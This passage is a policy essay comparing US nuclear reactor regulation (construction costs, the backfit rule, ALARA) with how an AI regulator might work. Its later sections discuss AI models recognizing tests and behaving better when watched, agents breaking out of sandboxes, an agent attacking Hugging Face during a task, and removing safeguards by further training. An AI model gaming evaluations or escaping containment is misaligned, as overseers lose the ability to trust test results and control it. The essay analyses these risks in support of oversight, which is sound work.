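American nuclear power stopped growing. Longstreth and colleagues date the last orders of that era to 1978. American plants have produced between 769 and 809 terawatt-hours of electricity a year since 2006, according to Roger Pielke in AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* China had almost no nuclear power in the early 1990s but produced 488 terawatt-hours in 2025, and its output is rising.

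The NRC rarely refused a license outright, so if it stopped nuclear power, it did so mainly by making plants slow and expensive to build. Researchers disagree about how much of the expense came from regulation.

### What reactors cost to build

*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. It compares their "overnight" costs, meaning what each plant would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay.

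The cost of building American nuclear plants fell at first and then rose steeply. Pielke, citing this study, puts it in 2010 dollars at roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s and nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants finished after the Three Mile Island accident. Plants completed in the 1960s took three to five years to build, while later ones often took 12 to 16.

Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the study, blames regulation for much of this in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. He points to two sudden increases in cost and construction time. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 and the new rules that followed, reactors took more than two years longer to finish and cost about 25 percent more. Reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. About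 a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*.

Costs rose more slowly in most of the other countries, and they fell in South Korea, where a single company designs, builds and runs every plant. Lovering and her coauthors concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive over time.

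*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) disputed that conclusion. It pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era, and that the South Korean figures came from the utility and had no independent audit. It also calculated that the original study understated French construction costs by €33 billion, or more than 30 percent, mostly by leaving out interest.

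If costs rose in nearly every country, American regulators cannot be the only cause. But safety requirements may have raised costs elsewhere too. Nordhaus cites France's newest design, the EPR, which has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems. He estimates that it needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor.

The argument over interest matters because overnight costs hide much of the cost of delay. Suppose a plant needs $5 billion of work, and the owner borrows equal amounts at the start of each year:

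| Interest rate | Total if finished in 5 years | Total if finished in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $5.8 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 10 percent | $6.7 billion | $9.8 billion |

The seven extra years add $1.2 billion at the lower interest rate and $3.1 billion at the higher one. Rates were very high around 1980, when many American plants were half built, so a delay caused by the NRC was much more expensive than the same delay would have been in the 1960s. The added cost can't be cleanly divided between regulation and interest.

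The two reactors at Beaver Valley took 6 and 13 years to get from construction permit to operating license. Comparing them removes differences between sites, but the second reactor faced higher interest rates and weaker demand for electricity as well as new rules, so the delay can't be attributed to the rules alone. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was built during the same period in six years, at a cost of about $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the 2016 study. This shows that a builder could meet the new rules without taking 13 years, although one plant is not enough to show that the rules added little cost.

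### Where the extra money went

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used plants' accounts to look for the causes of cost overruns. They first checked whether plants became cheaper to build as builders gained experience. Across 107 American plants, each doubling of total nuclear capacity was associated with costs about 2.15 times as high. Planners usually assume costs will fall by 1 to 10 percent with each doubling.

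In three of the four standard reactor designs the MIT group studied, the first plant was the cheapest, so repeating a design did not usually lower costs. This weakens the popular explanation that American reactors were expensive because every one was different, though plants with the same reactor could still differ in their other buildings and equipment.

The group then divided the cost of one Westinghouse design into 61 parts and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. Regulation could still have caused much of that. The government database behind these figures lists the causes as a large number of new safety rules, constant redesign, and managers preoccupied with inspections. Workers had to redo finished work, and morale fell.

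The researchers also modeled the cost of the containment building from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and procedures that slowed work on the site, and about another 30 percent to research and redesign. Most of the rest came from workers getting less done for reasons other than direct regulatory requirements. In one survey of six plants, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials.

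The first of those figures is the closest anyone has come to measuring regulation's share, but it covers only part of regulation's effect on the containment building, and direct spending on that building made up just 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost. Some of the redesign was also meant to improve safety. The newer Westinghouse plant, for example, can cool itself without pumps in an emergency, but its steel containment shell is five times as thick. Assigning causes to categories also required judgment.

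Construction productivity has remained poor under more settled rules. At the two American reactor projects of the 2010s, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, workers placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned the project in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

Utilities placed their last reactor orders a year before the Three Mile Island accident, so the NRC's response to the accident cannot be why orders stopped. Koomey and colleagues add that 40 percent of all cancellations of American nuclear projects came before the accident. Regulation could still have contributed, since the AEC and the NRC had been adding requirements throughout the 1970s, but utilities also had other reasons to stop ordering reactors.

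Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. A utility that expects demand to grow 7 percent a year has to nearly double its capacity in ten years. At 3 percent, it needs only about a third more. Uncertainty about demand was a bigger problem for large reactors than for other plants, because utilities had to order them many years before they needed the power.

Utilities also had little reason to control costs, because state officials set electricity prices high enough to cover a utility's approved spending plus a profit. Nordhaus blames regulation for much of the expense but agrees that this system made utilities and reactor manufacturers less concerned about rising costs.

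State rules on electricity prices mattered again when interest in new reactors returned. The Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions* found that nearly all active proposals were in the Southeast, where utilities could charge customers for the cost of a plant, often before it opened. Demand was also growing faster there. The NRC regulated reactor safety in every state, so its rules cannot explain why companies proposed reactors mainly in one region.

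Then natural gas became cheap. Even *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*, published in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine sympathetic to nuclear power, describes cheap shale gas as a big obstacle to new reactors unless the government puts a price on carbon dioxide.

Scholl's objection is therefore partly right. Safety regulation made American reactors more expensive and was especially damaging when requirements changed during construction. But the evidence does not support the claim that the NRC alone stopped nuclear power.

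### Whether the plants became safer

The benefits of regulation are harder to measure than its costs. For example, GAO reported that the NRC found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, but a high number could mean that plants were dangerous or that inspectors were thorough.

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, tried to separate the two explanations using records of more than 1,000 NRC inspections. His statistical model allowed for violations that inspectors had missed and for problems that persisted between visits. He used it to compare how well different inspectors found violations, and to study whether undetected violations were associated with abnormal events at the plant. This is a better way to judge inspections than counting citations, though it cannot show how many accidents inspections prevented.

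Another approach is to study unplanned shutdowns. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) used 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 to estimate the risk that a running reactor would have one. Most of these shutdowns began with a scram, in which control rods shoot into the core to stop the chain reaction. A scram at high power puts severe stress on equipment and relies on safety systems that could fail.

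The average time a reactor ran before stopping grew from 26 days before the Three Mile Island accident to 53 days in 1986–91. These averages alone could mislead, because a reactor is more likely to stop soon after a long repair. After adjusting for this, David and colleagues still found that the risk of a reactor stopping fell substantially, mostly after 1985. The improvement was concentrated in plants that had been among the worst, and most of the others showed no significant change.

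This pattern fits the NRC and INPO's goal of bringing weak plants up to the standard of good ones. The timing also makes sense, because new training takes years to have an effect. American utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988. However, every plant came under stricter oversight at about the same time, so there were no plants without it to compare against. Some of the worst plants may also have had bad luck in the late 1970s and would have improved anyway.

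Around 2000, utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that competed on the open electricity market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes at the sold plants with changes at the others. It found fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions at the sold plants, and less radiation exposure among their workers, although many people had feared that the new owners would cut corners.

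Hausman reasons that an idle plant earns nothing on a competitive market, so its owner has good reason to prevent breakdowns. She warns that this depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and that an owner about to shut a reactor permanently might skip repairs. The result is also less certain than it first appeared. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were left out.

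None of these studies measured the risk of a meltdown, the accident that matters most. Suppose regulation cut that risk from one meltdown per 5,000 reactor-years to one per 20,000. A fleet of 94 reactors would run for 3,760 reactor-years in four decades. It would have an 83 percent chance of avoiding a meltdown at the lower rate and a 47 percent chance at the higher one. Forty years without a meltdown would therefore be weak evidence that regulation made plants four times safer rather than having no effect.

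The absence of a disaster does not prove either that the NRC's rules prevented one or that they were unnecessary.

### The harm from reactors nobody built

People also died because the United States kept burning coal, whose smoke causes heart and lung disease. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) estimates that if nuclear power had kept growing and replaced fossil fuels, it would have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths, $14 trillion in health costs and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions.

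These figures overstate the NRC's effect. The paper attributes the end of nuclear growth to the Three Mile Island accident and starts from an old goal of 1,000 American plants by 2000. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident, and because electricity demand was growing more slowly, they needed far fewer than 1,000 plants.

The harm could still be large for a single plant. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, and a coal plant would emit roughly 7.9 million tons of carbon dioxide to produce the same amount. The paper's totals work out to about one death for every 24,000 tons, so replacing that coal plant would save around 330 lives a year. The number could be much lower where coal plants have good filters, and lower still if the reactor replaced gas.

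Suppose a new safety rule delays the reactor by two years but halves the risk of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000. Over 40 years, the rule would save 20 lives on average, but two more years of coal power would kill about 660 people. Even if coal were only a tenth as deadly as estimated, the delay would kill more people than the rule would save.

A rule that delays a reactor can lead to deaths by keeping a coal plant open. This is the best argument against judging a nuclear rule only by the accidents it might prevent, but it holds only if the rule causes the delay and the utility would otherwise have closed the coal plant. If the reactor is late because of a steel shortage, for example, a faster review would not save any lives.

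### The backfit rule

The NRC does have a rule meant to stop it from adding requirements whatever they cost. A backfit is a new safety requirement for a plant that already has a license or a construction permit. Before ordering one, the NRC works through these questions:

1. Is the change necessary for adequate protection of the public? If so, the NRC must order it regardless of cost.
2. Does the plant need the change to comply with its license or an existing rule? If so, the NRC can order it without a cost-benefit test.
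3. If neither applies, would the change make the public substantially safer?
4. If it would, does the added safety justify the cost?

The NRC adopted the cost test in a 1985 rule. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1987 because it did not clearly bar the agency from considering cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC corrected the rule in 1988. By then, most of the plants that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had been finished or canceled.

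The imaginary plant described earlier, whose two backup cooling systems share a water supply, shows how the cost test works. Separating the supplies would cut its core damage frequency from 1.18 to 0.30 in 10,000 a year. Suppose the plant will run for 20 more years, and an accident would do $30 billion of damage. The expected benefit is:

0.000088 × 20 × $30 billion = $53 million

A $10 million repair would easily pass, while a $100 million repair would fail. But if the accident would do $200 billion of damage, roughly what Fukushima did, the benefit rises to $352 million and the $100 million repair passes too. The result depends heavily on figures that experts can only estimate, so both the owner and the NRC can dispute them.

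Another weakness of the cost test is that it assesses each change separately, although the changes affect each other once installed. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Nichols and Wildavsky warn that each new safety device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new dangers. A rule may therefore pass the test and still make the plant harder to run safely.

Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to set strict thresholds for when it can require design changes after construction has begun. Such changes were the most expensive problem of the 1970s and 1980s. But inspectors sometimes find a serious flaw halfway through construction, and fixing it then is cheaper than fixing it after the plant opens.

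### "As low as reasonably achievable"

The NRC limits how much radiation a plant may expose people to. The long-standing limits are 100 millirem a year for a member of the public and 5,000 for a worker. The NRC also requires owners to keep exposure below those limits where they reasonably can, a rule engineers call ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable."

The rule makes sense if even a tiny dose does some harm. That is the assumption of the linear no-threshold model, in which half the dose causes half the cancer risk and only a dose of zero is completely safe. A common estimate is that 1,000 millirem raises a person's chance of dying from cancer by about 5 in 10,000. At Three Mile Island, about 2 million people received an average of 1 millirem each. The model predicts:

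2,000,000 × 0.001 × 5/10,000 = 1 death

About 400,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect one more death or rule one out. Scientists can measure the effects of high doses, but at doses this low they have to rely on an assumption.

Nordhaus argues that the NRC spends enormous effort avoiding harm that may not exist. He thinks the expense comes mainly from reactor designs, which have grown more complicated to prevent tiny releases, and less from paperwork. He may be right, but the cost studies described above don't separate the cost of ALARA from that of other safety rules, so they can't show how much cheaper a reactor would be without it.

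The 2025 executive order told the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) opposes weakening them, because the government has no well-tested replacement. The paper also objects to hurrying the change for the sake of AI companies, which want nuclear power for their data centers and some of which have invested in the companies that would supply it. It argues that the public would bear more of the radiation risk without a clear benefit.

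Longstreth and colleagues, who generally want the NRC to work faster, recommended in July 2026 that it assess whether ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable," is worth keeping. It is sensible to assess the rule before deciding whether to drop it. Because the rule requires only reasonable reductions, the NRC could also keep it and set a dose below which owners no longer have to spend money on further reductions.

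### Mandate, deadlines and benefits for an AI regulator

Congress could borrow the structure of the backfit rule when it writes an AI regulator's mandate. The law would name a few dangers, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon, that a company must control whatever the cost. Beyond that minimum, the regulator would have to show that a new requirement did enough good to justify both its cost and the benefits people would lose. This would be safer than telling the regulator to weigh economic benefits in every decision, which could lead it to accept almost any risk from a very profitable model. Having to justify new requirements would also stop a cautious regulator from adding them forever.

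A regulator has to consider what people would use in the meantime to count the lost benefits of a delay fairly. When a reactor is delayed, an old coal plant may keep running, whereas when a new AI model is delayed, most people keep using the previous one and lose only the improvement. That loss is very small for a slightly better chatbot but could be large for a model that speeds up medical research.

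Suppose a new model would save 1,000 more lives a year than the old one. During a 60-day review, about 164 people would die whom the new model would have saved. To save at least as many lives, the review would have to lower the chance of a disaster that killed a million people by about 1 in 6,000. Nobody could measure such a small change in risk, but officials who order the delay are assuming that it is at least that large. The regulator should publish such estimates, because patients who might have benefited from a model are unlikely to lobby against the delay.

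Deadlines would help most if they covered new requirements as well as final decisions. Reactor builders could plan for a slow review more easily than for a rule that changed when the plant was half finished. An AI regulator that settles its main tests before training starts, as under an approach like Part 52's, should also have to justify in writing any test it adds later. For a newly discovered danger, it could impose a temporary requirement immediately and then have 90 days to justify keeping it.

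An AI regulator should also plan from the start for someone to check whether its rules work. Hausman could study the effects of selling nuclear plants because only half of the plants were sold. If a new AI rule applied first to some kinds of models and a year later to the rest, researchers could compare how often each group had incidents. Companies would need to record incidents the same way before and after the rule began, because otherwise stricter inspection would find more problems and make the safer models look worse.

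## Where the comparison between reactors and AI breaks down

The NRC designed its regulatory tools for machines that stay in one place for decades and do one job. Some of these tools would still work well for an AI regulator, some would work badly, and a few would not work at all.

Many critics of the comparison have nuclear weapons in mind. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI will be harder to contain than the bomb because dozens of companies in several countries are developing it. Kierans and colleagues answer such criticism by comparing AI instead with civilian power plants, which are also useful products that could fail catastrophically. This comparison is fairer, but AI models still differ from reactors in ways that affect almost everything a regulator does.

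### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for papers and policy reports in English, then followed up their references. She kept works that engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, and sorted them into four problem areas:

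- the early years of a powerful technology, including scientists' attempts to keep fission research secret;
- international security, including arms races and deterrence;
- international agencies and treaties;
- safety regulation within a country.

Many who write about international agencies doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency could work, because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Hatz calls the works on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic." They suggest that a country can adapt methods that already work for reactors, aircraft and other dangerous technologies. Several recommend a single outside overseer with a clear mandate, and one recommends that companies decide in advance which incidents they will report.

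This optimism is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hatz included only works that examined a nuclear case in detail and made recommendations. Someone who thinks the comparison is useless has little reason to write such a paper. She also describes the domestic group as fairly new, and no government has yet tried most of its proposals on frontier AI.

Hatz mainly argues that an analogy can be useful even when two technologies are not very similar. It can supply concepts, make bold proposals easier to discuss, and show what has failed before. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve America's lead. An AI treaty that locked in one country's advantage might fail for the same reason.

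She is right about these uses, but nearly all her examples concern weapons and treaties. She also accepts that copying a policy directly requires a much closer similarity. Giving an AI regulator the NRC's powers would be direct copying, so anyone who proposes it has to check whether each power would work for AI.

### Reactors stay put, but models can be copied

The NRC knows where all 94 power reactors are, and nobody can move one. A model with 500 billion weights (its numerical settings), stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, so a thief could carry it away on a portable drive. Even Bhardwaj, who wants AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry, concedes in Live Science that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms and that nuclear facilities are harder to hide than a model's weights.

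Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than running one. Suppose the model needs 1.5 × 10²⁶ calculations, and the company has 100,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second. Training would take about 43 days in a data center that uses as much electricity as a small city. A regulator can inspect that building, much as the NRC inspects a reactor construction site. After training, though, the model could run on a few servers.

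A training permit therefore still works fairly well despite this difference, but an order to shut a model down works only if the company controls every copy. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone who has downloaded a model can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. The theft of a model is the closest equivalent to a release of radiation, because nobody can reverse it. The regulator should treat computer security as seriously as the NRC treats the containment building.

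AI companies also want their models to be widely used. Their customers use the model itself, while a utility's customers use only the electricity its reactor produces. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* draws a similar contrast with nuclear weapons, which governments keep in strict custody. The NRC licenses the individual operators who run a reactor, but no agency could license hundreds of millions of chatbot users. A company could still check the identity of the much smaller number who want advanced help with hacking or biology.

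### Engineers understood reactors better than developers understand models

Reactor engineers had equations for heat, water and steam, and they could test one part of a plant at a time. If a fuel tube became brittle at a certain temperature in a laboratory, a similar tube would probably do the same in a reactor. The AEC could therefore require a company to calculate what would happen in a design-basis accident, but no comparable calculation can predict everything a new AI model will do.

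Engineers did not fully understand reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that the Reactor Safety Study overlooked earthquakes and aging equipment. The AEC also licensed large plants before it knew how well their emergency cooling would work. But physics limited how wrong the engineers could be. Even if they misjudged where the cooling water would flow, they knew roughly how much decay heat it had to remove. Nobody knows of a similar limit on what a frontier model might do.

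This difference rules out design-basis analysis for the model itself, but the method still works for the equipment around it. A company could calculate whether its sandbox would still contain the model if one barrier failed, or whether its monitoring would survive a power cut. Some of the works Hatz reviewed also recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. This is far more practical for the sandbox's software than for a neural network with billions of settings.

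AI failures can be much easier to study than reactor failures because developers can produce them in tests that do little damage. An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model in a sealed environment and study every mistake, whereas nobody could melt down a thousand reactors to learn how they fail. The company can also record everything that happens inside the model, although researchers can interpret only part of it. An AI regulator should therefore rely more on experiments and less on calculations than the NRC does. A lack of failure data is a serious obstacle to estimating the risk of a catastrophe, but it is a much smaller problem for common mistakes.

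### Reactors last for decades, but models last for months

Executive Order 14300 gives the NRC up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor, which may then run for 40 years or more. If a company releases a new frontier model every six months, it would release three during an 18-month review. The Council on Foreign Relations also warns that certifying a system once fails when the system keeps changing.

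One long review before operation is therefore a poor fit for AI. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead, wants "careful, time-consuming planning" before a release, according to Engadget. Companies could do much of that planning before they train a model, but the rest would require them to release models less often. The regulator would get more lasting value from examining how a company works than from examining any one model, because a weak security team or a habit of ignoring warnings can outlast several generations of models.

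Operating experience also goes out of date sooner in AI than in nuclear power. The valve that stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977 was a useful warning because other plants would use similar equipment for decades. A flaw in an AI model matters less once the company retires the model, unless the next one has the same flaw. Investigators should therefore check the company's newer models for the flaw before taking a year to write a report on the old one.

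Backfits, however, would be much easier for AI. After the Browns Ferry fire, some plant owners spent decades trying to separate or protect cables in finished buildings. An AI company can often add a new filter or monitor to every copy of its model within days. Some problems would take longer to fix because the company might have to retrain the model, and a hurried fix could cause a new fault. But the regulator would have less reason than the NRC to protect companies from new requirements after approval.

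### Reactors have one use, but models have many

A reactor makes electricity, and its main danger to the public is radiation. The NRC can therefore compare a broken pump with a badly trained operator by estimating how much each adds to the core damage frequency. Klyman and Piliero note that the same AI system could help scientists develop a drug or help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. No single measure covers neurotoxins, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control. An AI regulator could still grade problems by color, but it would need a separate scale for each danger.

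Some critics reject the whole comparison because of this difference. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that nuclear policy is not a sound basis for regulating AI because AI is too general a technology.

European law offers a partial solution. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act has one set of rules for risky uses, such as hiring, and another for general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes a model belongs in the second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The United States could divide the work similarly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). It could continue to judge those devices, while a frontier regulator dealt with the few dangers that come from the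 underlying model.

Critics also argue that nuclear technology had a clear line between safe and dangerous uses, whereas AI does not. In the essay *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich replies that the nuclear line was never so clear. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons, she writes, involved disagreement about where the line was, and governments had to negotiate it.

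Röhrlich writes about weapons, but people also had to argue over reactor safety limits, as they did at the emergency-cooling hearings. An AI regulator could negotiate limits too, so the lack of an obvious threshold is not a good reason to go without them. But the regulator would have less to guide it, because nobody can measure when help with biology becomes dangerous as precisely as a laboratory can measure when metal becomes brittle.

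### A model may behave differently in a test

A reactor's emergency pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. Test results can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 real tasks, but it recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves safely in those. An evaluator who ran 3,000 tests would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no dangerous behavior. If the model never recognized a test, that chance would be 5 percent.

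Tests before release are therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI than for reactors. This makes it more important to monitor a model during real work and to have barriers that hold even if the model tries to get past them.

Plant security offers a better precedent here than equipment testing. The NRC requires owners to be able to defend a plant against a specified kind of armed attack, and it stages a mock attack at each plant at least once every three years. The mock attackers look for weak points and plan their attack around them. An AI regulator could test a sandbox the same way, by having skilled hackers and AI agents try to break out. They should be free to use routes the company doesn't expect. War on the Rocks notes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a task that its designers had thought impossible.

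### The experts work for the companies

In 1954 the government had to share its technical data before companies could build reactors, whereas with AI the government needs data from the companies. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

This weakens the regulator's ability to check a company's claims. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), David Victor credits INPO's success partly to the experts the industry supplied, and warns that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. But the difference is one of degree, since the NRC also depends on companies for most of its test data. It can still refuse a license if the data are poor.

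Some of the researchers Hatz reviewed would have private auditors examine a company's management and security, and government staff run the most important safety tests. This would let the government use its few experts where a friendly or careless auditor could do the most harm.

### The argument for defending the target instead

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept part of the comparison. They think nuclear power, rather than nuclear weapons, is the right analogy for AI accidents. They argue that countries never raced to build unsafe reactors, because an accident would harm the people near the plant. They expect that countries that use AI carelessly will also suffer most of the resulting harm.

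Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose licenses for powerful models. They argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. A swindler and a salesman might both ask for a persuasive email, and the request would not show which was which. Criminals could also ignore licensing rules, and the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. If licensing left only a few companies in the market, one flaw could affect everyone who depended on their models. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into defending the likely targets, for example with better email filters and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

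The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, the government would have to restrict more and more models and research. The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unexpected abilities justify keeping some products off the market.

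This is a strong argument against relying on licenses to stop AI from spreading, but licenses can also make the licensed company's systems safer. A rule that made OpenAI build a stronger sandbox would reduce the risk from OpenAI's agents, whatever its competitors did. And a delay of a few months can be valuable if software companies use it to fix weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

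The NRC also requires both strong safety equipment to prevent accidents and evacuation plans in case they happen, because either may fail. An AI policy could similarly require licenses and strengthen the defenses of hospitals and power grids. It is harder to agree on whether those defenses could cope with the worst disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an AI system to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with serious decisions. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, and nobody had trusted them with anything outside the test.

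Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has argued for using nuclear-style safety methods in AI, also worries about AI's influence on nuclear regulation. She and Sofia Guerra oppose weakening radiation rules for the sake of AI companies. They also object to plans to have AI write reactor licensing documents, because writing them is meant to make engineers think through why a plant is safe. The same objection applies to an AI company that lets its own model write its safety case, since the company might get a persuasive document without anyone having thought through why the model is safe.

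### What other regulators do better

Klyman and Piliero suggest looking beyond nuclear weapons for comparisons to AI and drawing lessons from fields such as aviation, drugs and finance. Each of these fields has at least one feature that suits AI better than the NRC's approach does.

Like AI companies, aircraft makers produce many copies of one design, so a single flaw can affect every copy. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Aviation also makes it easier for pilots to admit mistakes. They can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. Kierans and colleagues also recommend copying aviation's software standards, which require developers to document their work so that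 others can trace each requirement to the finished program. That would work for a sandbox or monitoring system, but not for a neural network, because its developers never write most of its behavior as separate requirements.

Like AI developers, drug companies cannot fully predict what a product will do from its design. They test a drug on small groups of people before larger ones, and the FDA then approves it for particular uses. *Certified Safe* recommends that the government consider a similar approval system for frontier AI after building up the necessary expertise. The comparison with drugs is limited because volunteers in a drug trial agree to take the risk, while a model that escapes during a test can harm people who never agreed to it.

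Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, the industry's own regulator, which can fine or expel them. INPO has no such legal power. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A similar body for AI would hold secrets about every leading model, and foreign spies would have good reason to target it.

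| Regulation | Decision on which it may be the best model for AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Who inspects, and who can stop work | A few companies do dangerous work at known sites before the public sees a product |
| Aviation | How to learn from accidents and near misses | Many copies share one flaw, and people can report mistakes to someone other than the regulator |
| Drugs | What a company must prove, and when | Nobody can predict all the effects from the design, so testing starts small and approval covers particular uses |
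| Securities | How much the industry can inspect itself | Membership is compulsory, and a federal agency supervises the industry's own regulator |
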